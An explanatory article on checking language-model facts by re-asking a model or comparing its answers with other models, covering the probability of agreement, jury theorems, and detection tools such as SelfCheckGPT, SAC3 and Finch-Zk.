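# Checking a language model's facts by asking or questioning with other models

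## Fabricated details and why one model's word is not enough

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write things that are false. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. The usual way to check a claim is to look it up, but when no reference source is at hand or there are too many claims, other language models can serve as a rough check. A user can put the same question to several models and compare their answers, or have a second model question the first to expose contradictions in its statements. Both methods depend on the idea that true answers tend to be consistent and made-up ones tend to vary.

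The main concern is fabricated details, which are specifics such as names, dates or titles that a model produces without any fact behind them.

### How a model produces a detail it has no basis for

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software then randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. Because of this random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

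In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had models write quiz questions about made-up concepts for other models to answer. One question was "Which two particles are involved in the Peterson interaction?" Physics has no Peterson interaction. Suppose a model's reply begins "The Peterson interaction involves the". In physics writing, sentences that start this way go on to name a particle, so the names of particles get most of the probability. If "electron" has a probability of 0.4, "photon" 0.3 and "proton" 0.2 (invented figures), ten runs will probably produce a mixture of the three. Each word is a reasonable continuation of the words before it, and the procedure doesn't include checking a list of known interactions. The model could also reply that no such interaction exists, but the chance of that depends on how probable training has made such a reply.

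It would be too quick to put all the blame on writing one word at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors follow from fitting a model to a body of text at all, even if every statement in that text is true. Their argument goes by way of a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid: label a statement as valid or as an error, when half the examples are valid and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this task. One calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. A model that labels badly must then also write badly, at roughly twice the rate:

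err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, err_IIV is its error rate on the labelling task, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and of erroneous plausible statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. The labelling error is large, because no pattern distinguishes a stranger's true birthday from any other day. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

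That bound concerns base models, which have gone through only this first stage. Developers then train the model further, and they could in principle teach it to refuse to answer or say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

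Training on human preferences pushes models in the same direction. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so a model may carry a usable signal of its own uncertainty even when its wording doesn't show it.

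### Three kinds of falsehood

Models produce false statements of at least three kinds, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

A model may give a wrong detail about a real thing. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia names Jeddah instead of Riyadh. A correct answer exists, and another source, human or machine, may well supply it.

A model may also invent details about something that does not exist. Naming any pair of particles for the Peterson interaction is an example, and so is answering "Sarah Collins in 2022" when asked who first travelled to Mars, another of the survey's examples. No specific answer to such a question can be right, so the correct response is to refuse to answer or to say that the thing does not exist.

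Finally, a model may repeat a widespread false belief that it learned from text. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) reports such a case with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model was asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the American civil rights movement. The answer key names Claudette Colvin, who did so nine months before Rosa Parks. The model kept choosing Parks, probably because the popular version of the story is far more common online. The mistake was not a sampling error.

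These falsehoods produce different patterns of answers when someone repeats the question. The answers vary if nothing in the training text favours one birthday over another, but they agree when a great many web pages carry the same mistake. Answers about a nonexistent entity are harder to predict, since no text determines the answer but the wording of the question may still suggest one.

### Asking the same model again

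Invented answers tend to vary, so the simplest check is to ask one model the same question several times and compare its answers. Suppose someone asks a model about the Peterson interaction in five separate conversations and gets these replies: electron and photon; proton and pion; electron and neutrino; electron and photon; two quarks. The first reply is the one to be checked. Of the other four, one matches it and three do not, so the inconsistency score is 3/4, or 0.75. Asking five times for the capital of Saudi Arabia might produce "Riyadh" every time, for a score of 0. The user picks a threshold, say 0.5, and distrusts any answer that scores above it. Agreement among several answers from one model is called self-consistency.

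Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales brought this check into wide use with *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). They observed that the words "Lionel Messi is a" leave a model with one very probable continuation, while "John Smith is a" leaves it with many that are about equally probable. A user who cannot see the probabilities can still see their effect by sampling again. The researchers tested the method on 238 biographical passages by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with 1,908 sentences in all. For each passage, the method drew 20 more samples and scored every sentence by how well they supported it. These scores picked out the false sentences better than scores computed from the model's token probabilities. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no database and no access to the model's internals. However, the passages were all about people, and biographies are full of dates and places, which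 vary between samples when a model guesses.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its answers were scattered: in three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Comparing any two of these answers would have shown that the model was guessing.

### When the same falsehood comes back every time

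A self-consistency check fails when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. In *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT answered the question "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" wrongly on every attempt. Asked whether 3691 is prime, which it is, the model under test said no because 7 and 13 divide it. It said no again when the question was repeated, but on one of the repeats it gave the factors as 7 and 19. A check that compares only the verdicts would have accepted the answer despite this change.

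Comparing a model's answers with one another can also cast doubt on a true statement. When asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

Ganesh and colleagues measured how common these stable errors are by giving 16 openly available models multiple-choice questions from eight factual benchmarks. They put each question in 10 to 50 variants, for instance with the answer options in a different order, and counted a model as consistent on a question if two randomly chosen variants drew the same answer at least 80% of the time. Models with the same accuracy differed a great deal in consistency. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct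 both got about 35% right, but Llama2 changed its answer under some variant on 61% of the questions and Llama3 on only 31%. Most errors were stable on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about popular misconceptions, while on Med-HALT a much larger share appeared only with some forms of the prompt.

The study then tested four scores for detecting hallucinations that use only the model under test. One measures how improbable the chosen answer is, and another measures how evenly the probability spreads over the options. A third compares the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer. The fourth, SelfCheck, appends the answer and asks the model "Is the above statement correct?" For each of the 16 models, the researchers averaged each score over the correct answers and over the incorrect ones, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across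 the models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. With four scores and three benchmarks, there were twelve tests of each kind. At the 5% significance level, eleven of the twelve separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, and six separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On TruthfulQA, all four scores tracked consistency and none reliably tracked correctness, although two came close.

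Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detection techniques detect consistency and not correctness, which is slightly stronger than their results support. Half of the tests for correctness succeeded, and on Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the SelfCheck score separated right from wrong answers but narrowly failed to separate consistent from inconsistent ones. This SelfCheck score comes from asking the model once for a verdict, whereas *SelfCheckGPT* compared repeated samples. The models date from 2021 to 2024, the questions were all multiple choice, and a test on averages does not measure how well a score sorts individual answers. Still, the TruthfulQA result is what one would expect if a model's confidence reflects how firmly it learned something, whether or not it is true.

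### Two remedies, and how to score them

When a model repeats a falsehood confidently, its answer needs a check that does not depend on that confidence, such as asking other models. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles. GPT-4o dated the work to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek-R1 to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama 4 Scout to 2007 at MIT. All three were wrong about the title and the year. Because the answers differed, a reader could have told that at least two were wrong without looking up the dissertation. In the case of 3691, a second model correctly answered that the number is prime, and its disagreement with the first revealed the error.

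The other option is to question the model that made the claim. An examiner model might ask who discovered the Peterson interaction, in what year, and what force it involves, and then look for contradictions in the answers. Even rewording a question can be enough to expose a contradiction. The model that kept denying that 3691 is prime answered "yes" to "Is the number 3691 prime?"

Researchers compare such checks by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that get flagged. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and a check flags 25 claims, of which 15 are false. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Missing the stable error about pi would lower a check's recall, and the false alarm over the senator would lower its precision.

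F1 combines the two in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this comes to 0.9 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so it is hard to get a good score by doing well on only one. A check that flagged all 100 claims would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average would be 0.60, but the F1 would be 0.33.

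Precision also depends on how many of the claims are false to begin with. The check in the example catches three quarters of the false claims and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 true ones, or one in eight. If only 4 of 100 claims are false, the same check will catch 3 of them and wrongly flag 12 of the 96 true ones. Its recall is still 0.75, but its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to the check's precision on a model that is usually right.

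## Why agreement between models counts as evidence, and how much

If the three models asked about Adam Kalai's dissertation had all given the same title, most readers would have believed it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis set out the reasoning behind that belief in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence by itself, but witnesses who were making things up would probably tell different stories, since a false story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices". Lewis compared invented stories matching by chance to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

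For language models, the argument has three premises:

1. Models that know a fact give the same answer to a question about it.
2. Models that do not know it invent answers, and the inventions spread over many possibilities.
3. The models invent independently of one another.

If all three are true, two models will often agree on true details and rarely on fabricated ones, so agreement favours truth.

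### From coincidence to probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here are the chance that a detail is true divided by the chance that it is fabricated:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | true) / P(agree | fabricated)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means agreement is ten times as likely for a true detail as for a fabricated one. A ratio of 1 means agreement provides no evidence.

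The bottom of the fraction is the chance that two inventions coincide. Suppose the target model invents answer i with probability p_i, and the checking model invents it with probability q_i. If they invent independently, both give answer i with probability p_i × q_i. Adding this up over all possible answers gives the chance of a coincidence:

P(coincidence) = Σ p_i q_i

In an illustrative case, a target model and a second model are each asked for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century chemist. A model that doesn't know the year picks at random from 40 plausible ones. If neither model knows and they pick independently, they match 1/40 of the time, or 2.5%. If the target model's year is true, the second model gives the same year 90% of the time. Agreement is therefore 0.90/0.025 = 36 times as likely for a true year as for an invented one. If the odds that the year is true were even before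 the check, agreement raises them to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If only one in ten of the target model's birth years is true, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The starting odds in the example depend on how often the target model gets such years right, not on how improbable any particular year is before anyone names it. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) explains why, using a fair lottery. A witness who reports the winning number reports something very improbable, but only because the number is so specific, and this does not make the witness less credible.

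The checking model also has to know at least some of these facts. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses will establish their story even if none of them has any credibility alone. Lewis had thought that they needed a little. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. The birth-year example shows why. A model that picks years at random will match a true year 1/40 of the time and a false one just as often, so the likelihood ratio is 1, even though a match is surprising in both cases. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) points out that such results do not apply when the testimonies agree on incidental details, as when two models both add the same unusual middle name to their answer.

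### When models share a default answer

So far the models have invented independently. Now suppose that when neither model knows the year, both fall back on the same wrong one 30% of the time, perhaps because a better-known chemist had the same surname. The other 70% of the time they invent independently, as before. The chance that they agree on a fabricated year is now

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.025 = 0.3175

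The likelihood ratio falls from 36 to 0.90/0.3175, or about 2.8. Starting from even odds, the chance that an agreed year is wrong therefore rises from about 3% to 26%.

Asking more models does not help if they all share the same default. With a third model, independent inventions almost never coincide, but all three still give the same wrong year 30% of the time. Even if the models always agreed on true years, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Starting from even odds, no number of agreeing models could raise the probability that the year is correct above 77%. Reaching 95% would require a ratio of 19, so the shared default would have to occur less than about 5% of the time.

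Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, derived a general version of this ceiling for courtrooms. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and every juror reasonably but wrongly takes it as proof that the person was there. Let p(1) be the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and p(0) the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. As the jury grows, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous guilty verdict approaches

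p(1) / (1 − p(0))

The denominator of this fraction is the chance of misleading evidence against an innocent person, which corresponds to the 30% in the birth-year example. Dietrich and List point out that if the ceiling is too low, even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot put guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) argues that once we allow for a systemic failure, more unanimous support can lower our confidence. This can happen in the birth-year example. Suppose each checking model independently repeats a true year 90% of the time, but every model repeats the shared default whenever there is one. Ten models will then all confirm a true year 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time, and a fabricated one 30% of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, so the probability that the year is true is 54%, compared with 74% after one model agreed.

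A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, which plays on the same title, *Too good to be true*, doubts a version of this result described in a news report. The report says that the chance that unanimous witnesses at a police line-up are right falls as more of them agree, until it is no better than a random guess. The blogger suspects that this depends heavily on an assumption of independence. The decline in the birth-year example does depend on that assumption, because the ten models failed on true years independently, which made unanimity on a true year rare. If all of them failed on the same 10% of true years, they would be unanimous on the other 90%, and the ratio would stay near 3 however many models agreed. The ceiling is therefore the firmer result, since the decline depends on models repeating a shared default more reliably than they repeat a fact.

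### What a disagreement is worth

If two models give different birth years, at least one of them is wrong. Whether the disagreement counts against the target model depends on how likely the checking model is to know the answer. This example assumes that a checking model that does not know the year is equally likely to guess any of the 40 possible years, and it ignores any default guesses the models share.

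For a famous person, there might be a 98% chance that the checking model has learned the year. If the target's year is true, the checking model will contradict it only when it hasn't learned the year and also guesses wrong, which happens about 2% of the time (0.02 × 0.975). If the target's year is false, the checking model will almost always contradict it. Disagreement is therefore about 51 times more likely when the year is false, so a reader who first gave the target's year a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 2%.

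For obscure people, the checking model might have learned the year in only 5% of cases. Because the rest of its answers are guesses, it will contradict a true year 93% of the time and a false year 98% of the time. The ratio is only 1.05, so a contradiction lowers the reader's confidence in the year from 50% to 49%.

| Chance that the checking model knows the year | Chance that the target's year is true, after agreement | Chance that the target's year is true, after disagreement |
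|---|---|---|
| 98% | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 50% | 98% | 33% |
| 5% | 76% | 49% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

All the rows start from even odds. Agreement is still useful in the 5% row. The checking model has seldom learned the year, but it matches by luck even less often, so a match probably means it has learned the year. Disagreement is almost useless in that row because a model that is guessing will contradict nearly any year, correct or not.

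A check that flags every disagreement will raise many false alarms about obscure but true details. There would be fewer if the checking model abstained whenever it didn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

Some disagreement is also normal in a large panel of good advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers will split on a yes-or-no question. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers vote for each answer about 61% of the time. A narrow split still calls for caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.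 In this model, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the margin, so an 8–6 vote is no stronger evidence than agreement between two such advisers.

### Where the premises weaken

Models that can answer a question correctly do not always give the same answer, as ChatGPT's varying replies about the US senator showed. Some questions also have more than one right answer, such as a request to name one of a chemist's students. But agreement can still be strong evidence despite these differences. If two models agreed on true birth years only 50% of the time instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 36 to 20, which would still raise a probability of 50% to 95%.

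A short list of possible answers weakens the evidence more. If the question is yes or no and the models guess evenly, they agree half the time. The ratio is then 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, and agreement raises a 50% probability only to 64%. Agreement can also be weak evidence when the list is long, if the models favour the same few answers. If two models both had the invented probabilities from the Peterson example (0.4, 0.3 and 0.2), they would choose the same one of the three particles 29% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04), more than ten times as often as in the birth-year example. The overlap can be even greater on real multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

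The independence premise is the hardest to secure. Models that run separately and never see each other's answers can still make correlated errors because of common causes, such as overlapping training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that human voters are independent because they don't influence one another. People who vote in secret may still have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot, noisy room, which makes their errors correlated.

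A shared prompt can also make models agree. "Which two particles are involved in the Peterson interaction?" implies that the interaction exists, that it belongs to particle physics and that it involves exactly two particles. Every model asked this question gets the same false premise and the same hint about what an answer should look like. Suppose models name two particles 95% of the time when an interaction is real and 80% of the time when it is not. The fact that a model names two particles is then only weak evidence that the interaction exists, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A second model's doing so may add even less, since the same wording prompted both. Comparing which particles the models name is more informative, although the wording can influence that too.

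Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, describe more exactly the independence that the argument needs. Two testimonies raise the probability of guilt more than one alone can if the crime "screens off" each testimony from the other. This means that once we know whether the crime happened, learning what one witness said does not help us predict what the other will say. The Peterson question can violate this condition. Even though we know that the interaction does not exist, if one model answers "electron and photon", we have some reason to expect the same from another, because the wording may favour that pair. Atkinson and Peijnenburg add that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a second model can still be useful when the two are somewhat dependent.

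Some evidence suggests that different models make different errors. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Llama model from Meta to estimate weights and prices from photographs. Taking the median of one temperature-zero answer from each model generally worked as well as or better than pooling repeated samples from a single model. On average, the median beat 68% of individual guesses. The researchers grant that the models may share training data, but argue that their errors tend to cancel. For one photograph of a person, the GPT and Qwen models guessed too low and the Llama model too high. These results are encouraging, but numerical estimates are a favourable case because high and low guesses can offset each other, whereas fabricated book titles can't be averaged.

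### Condorcet's jury theorem

Much of the theory of combining judgments goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose n voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each votes correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2, and their votes are independent. For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

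P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of fifteen 95%. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

The theorem needs only a small change for questions with many possible answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most common answer in a large independent group will be right as long as each voter is likelier to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise notes that the correct answer can win even when each language model is right less than half the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose each model gives the true birth year 20% of the time and spreads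 its other answers evenly over 39 wrong years. Each wrong year gets about 2%, so in a large panel the true year will get the most votes. But if the models share a default wrong year that draws 30% of the answers, that year will win instead. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can reverse the majority's advantage as well as reduce it.

Correlated errors can remove most of the gain from a majority vote, even when the vote is more accurate than any single model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that label speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same underlying model but give it different examples or context. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and a majority vote reached 87.7%, one percentage point above the best classifier. If their errors had been independent, the vote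 would have reached about 94%, a gain of more than seven points.

A common way to express this loss is the effective size of a group, which *Multi-agent Scaling* takes from work by Philip Boland in 1989 and Krishna Ladha in 1992. If every pair among N voters has correlation ρ, the effective size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between voters is ρ = 0.25, nine voters provide as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that number above four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models is equivalent to about two independent voters.

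The effect of dependence on a very large group varies with its source. Earlier work, as Dietrich and List describe it, looked at jurors who follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought. If the resulting correlations are not too high, the majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the jury grows, but more slowly. Shared evidence changes the limit itself. If you knew a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, you would naturally infer that the evidence was misleading and that the eleventh juror would probably vote to acquit too. In Dietrich and List's model, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it beyond that.

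The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems explains why averages can hide this problem. A voter can be right on most questions overall but wrong on most questions of a particular kind. The bus-seat question may be of that kind for language models. If most models have learned the popular version of the story, a larger panel will be even more likely to name Rosa Parks.

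## Comparing one model's answer with the answers of others

Most answers are harder to compare than those in the birth-year example, which either matched or did not. Two accurate paragraphs about the same person will differ in their wording and in the facts they include, so checking an answer requires finding its separate claims and deciding whether other answers support them.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, present Finch-Zk, a program that compares one model's answer with those of other models. "Zero-knowledge" means that the program consults no database or search engine. One of their examples is an eleven-sentence biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that names the wrong university.

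### From a biography to a score

Finch-Zk splits the target model's answer into sentences. According to the third sentence of the biography, Lamport was born in New York City in 1941 and received a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1972. The doctorate was in fact from Brandeis University. The sentence makes five claims, and a check that works by sentence will flag all five if one is wrong. Splitting the text more finely would locate the error more precisely but take more queries.

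The program also prepares seven versions of the question, here a request for a short passage about Lamport. One is the original. Two add a fixed instruction, either to think step by step or to write at least 1,000 words. For the other four, a language model rephrases the question, adds sentences before it, adds sentences after it, or breaks it into smaller questions. Rewording can change a wrong answer, as it did with the prime number 3691.

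Finch-Zk then collects ten new answers from four checking models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It shuffles the models and the versions of the question and cycles through both lists, so each model gives two or three answers. The models answer without seeing the biography or one another's answers.

Another model, the judge, compares every sentence of the biography with every fresh answer. Its prompt contains the question, the whole biography, the sentence to be checked and one fresh answer as a reference. The judge must reply "no" if the sentence directly contradicts the reference, "neutral" if the reference contains too little information on the subject, and "yes" otherwise. This requires no prior knowledge of Lamport, since the judge only has to compare two texts. The default judge is Claude 3 Haiku, which Goel and colleagues chose for speed.

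Finally, the program combines the verdicts on each sentence. If S fresh answers support the sentence, C contradict it and N are neutral, its score is

score = (4C + 0.5N) / (4C + 2S + N)

A contradiction counts as 1 with a weight of 4, a neutral verdict as 0.5 with a weight of 1, and support as 0 with a weight of 2. The program labels a sentence accurate if it scores 0.33 or less, contradicted if it scores 0.67 or more, and neutral in between.

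Suppose five of the ten answers name Brandeis, one names Berkeley and four leave out this part of Lamport's life (invented figures). The score is then 22/26, or 0.85, and the program flags the sentence. With these weights, two contradictions are enough to flag a sentence if the other eight answers are neutral, and enough to prevent the label "accurate" even if the other eight support it.

In the actual run, Finch-Zk flagged the third sentence and passed the other ten. The biography's average score was only 0.10, which shows how easily an average can hide one bad sentence. Finch-Zk labels the whole text non-factual if it flags any sentence, whatever the average.

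Finch-Zk may have missed a second error. It accepted a sentence that lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among Lamport's employers. Its improved biography lists SRI International as an employer instead, and mentions the institute only as the university where he took his first degree.

### How much comes from other models, and how much from rewording

Goel and colleagues tested Finch-Zk's error detection on FELM, a set of 847 questions with answers from ChatGPT. The questions cover general knowledge, science, writing, reasoning and mathematics, and human annotators had marked the errors in 4,425 segments of the answers. For whole responses, Finch-Zk reached an F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.483 for GPT-4 judging the answers directly and 0.569 for GPT-4 with retrieved documents. GPT-4 is older than the models in Finch-Zk, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than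 the methods.

The comparison with SelfCheckGPT is fairer, because both methods used ten fresh answers and Goel and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT the same improvements to its judge prompt. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.620. Both methods found about 53% of the faulty responses, but Finch-Zk raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.838 against SelfCheckGPT's 0.737.

| Source of the ten fresh answers, and judge | F1 for sentences | F1 for whole responses |
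|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT: Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.468 | 0.620 |
| Finch-Zk: Claude 4 Sonnet, with varied questions | 0.485 | 0.620 |
| Finch-Zk: four models, with varied questions | 0.492 | 0.651 |
| Finch-Zk: four models, one verdict on the whole response | – | 0.465 |
| Finch-Zk: four models, Llama 4 Scout as judge | 0.533 | 0.763 |

Using four models instead of one raised the F1 by 0.031 for whole responses and by 0.007 for sentences. The effect of rewording the question is harder to isolate, because Goel and colleagues did not test four models with the original question alone. The closest comparison is between SelfCheckGPT and Finch-Zk with only Claude 4 Sonnet. It suggests that rewording raises the F1 by 0.017 for sentences and not at all for whole responses, although the two methods also differ in other ways. All these differences are small. Increasing the number of fresh answers from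 five to twenty was enough to lower the F1 for whole responses from 0.667 to 0.645.

The table also understates the value of a second model. ChatGPT wrote the answers in FELM, so even the rows that use only Claude 4 Sonnet compare one model's claims with another's. The table therefore measures how much three extra checking models add to the first, but not how much the first adds to a model checking its own answers.

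The judge made a much larger difference. When it gave one verdict on the whole response, it missed more than two thirds of the faulty responses. When it judged each sentence separately, replacing the default judge, Claude 3 Haiku, with Llama 4 Scout raised recall from 0.532 to 0.805 and lowered precision from 0.838 to 0.725. The fresh answers evidently contained many contradictions that Claude 3 Haiku had overlooked.

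Finch-Zk can also use the fresh answers to correct the target, and this tests model diversity more cleanly. On GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71.7% by itself and 75.8% after correction with answers from four models, a gain of eight questions. When Claude 4 Sonnet itself supplied all ten fresh answers, still with varied questions, its score stayed at 71.7%. The whole gain therefore came from the other models. However, eight questions is a small gain, and correction with only three fresh answers lowered the score to 69.7%.

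SAC3, an earlier system by Zhang and colleagues, measured the effect of rewording separately. They checked answers from GPT-3.5 and compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They used 250 examples each from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and Natural Questions, which come from Google searches.

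Asking GPT-3.5 the same question ten times gave an AUROC of 0.742 on HotpotQA and 0.705 on Natural Questions. Asking it ten rewordings of the question, once each, gave 0.813 and 0.772. Rewording therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both datasets without using another model.

Using a second model helped less consistently. When Guanaco-33b, an open model, answered the reworded questions, the AUROC was 0.880 on HotpotQA but only 0.727 on Natural Questions. With the smaller Falcon-7b, the figures were 0.830 and 0.675, and the second was worse than for GPT-3.5's checks on itself. Adding Guanaco's scores to those from rewording gave 0.870 and 0.772, close to the better of the two methods on each set.

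Rewording probably helped more in SAC3 than on FELM because Zhang and colleagues asked the target model the reworded questions, which could change a wrong answer that depended on the original phrasing. On FELM, the reworded questions went to models that had not made the claim.

### Pooling the answers of a team

The methods so far test one model's answer against the rest. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, instead treat several models as a team, or consortium. They divide a budget of about 40 answers per question evenly among the members and group the answers by meaning. The largest group supplies the team's answer, and the spread over the groups shows how doubtful it is. They measure the spread by its entropy,

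H = − Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of the answers in group i. Unanimity gives an entropy of 0, and a wider spread gives a higher one.

If one model always names Berkeley as Lamport's university, forty of its answers have an entropy of 0, which suggests no doubt. If that model is instead one of four that give ten answers each, and the other three always name Brandeis, the shares are 0.25 for Berkeley and 0.75 for Brandeis. The team's answer is then Brandeis, with an entropy of 0.56 that reflects the disagreement.

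Till and colleagues built teams from 15 models and tested them on eleven sets of questions. Each team drew the same total number of answers as each of its members did alone. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% distinguished right from wrong answers better than their best member, with an AUROC 1.8% higher on average. The gain over the median member, 5.6%, is more relevant to a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

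Random teams did much worse. Only 8% of 1,000 random teams beat their best member's AUROC, and on average they fell 4% short of it, although 72% still beat the median member. Weak members often disagree with correct answers, which makes those answers look doubtful. Strong models gain more from being in a team. Till and colleagues suspect this is because strong models make more consistent mistakes, which are hard to detect by asking the same model again.

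These results come from multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where a simple program can group the answers. A biography would first need the splitting and judging that Finch-Zk does. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) replaces the vote with a trained model that picks the final answer using features such as how similar the answers are and how they cluster.

### Consulting a second model only when in doubt

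Comparing answers takes many queries. For the Lamport biography, which has eleven sentences, Finch-Zk needs ten fresh answers, 110 verdicts, and a few queries to reword the question. If the judge rates all the sentences against an answer in one query, only ten verdict queries are needed.

Goel and colleagues report that an answer from Claude 4 Sonnet on GPQA-diamond cost about one cent. Checking it with ten fresh answers cost 35 cents, compared with 28 cents for SelfCheckGPT. Using three fresh answers and one judge query for each reduced the cost of the check to 8 cents. Such savings need not hurt detection. On FELM, three fresh answers gave nearly the same F1 as ten (0.646 against 0.651), and judging all the sentences together raised F1 to 0.717. In SAC3, extra rewordings helped less after about five.

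Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, try to save queries by using a second model only for some questions. Their method draws ten answers from the target model and measures the average disagreement between pairs of them. It accepts the target's answer if disagreement is low and flags it if disagreement is high. In the middle range, it also draws ten answers from the second model and decides based on how much the two sets disagree.

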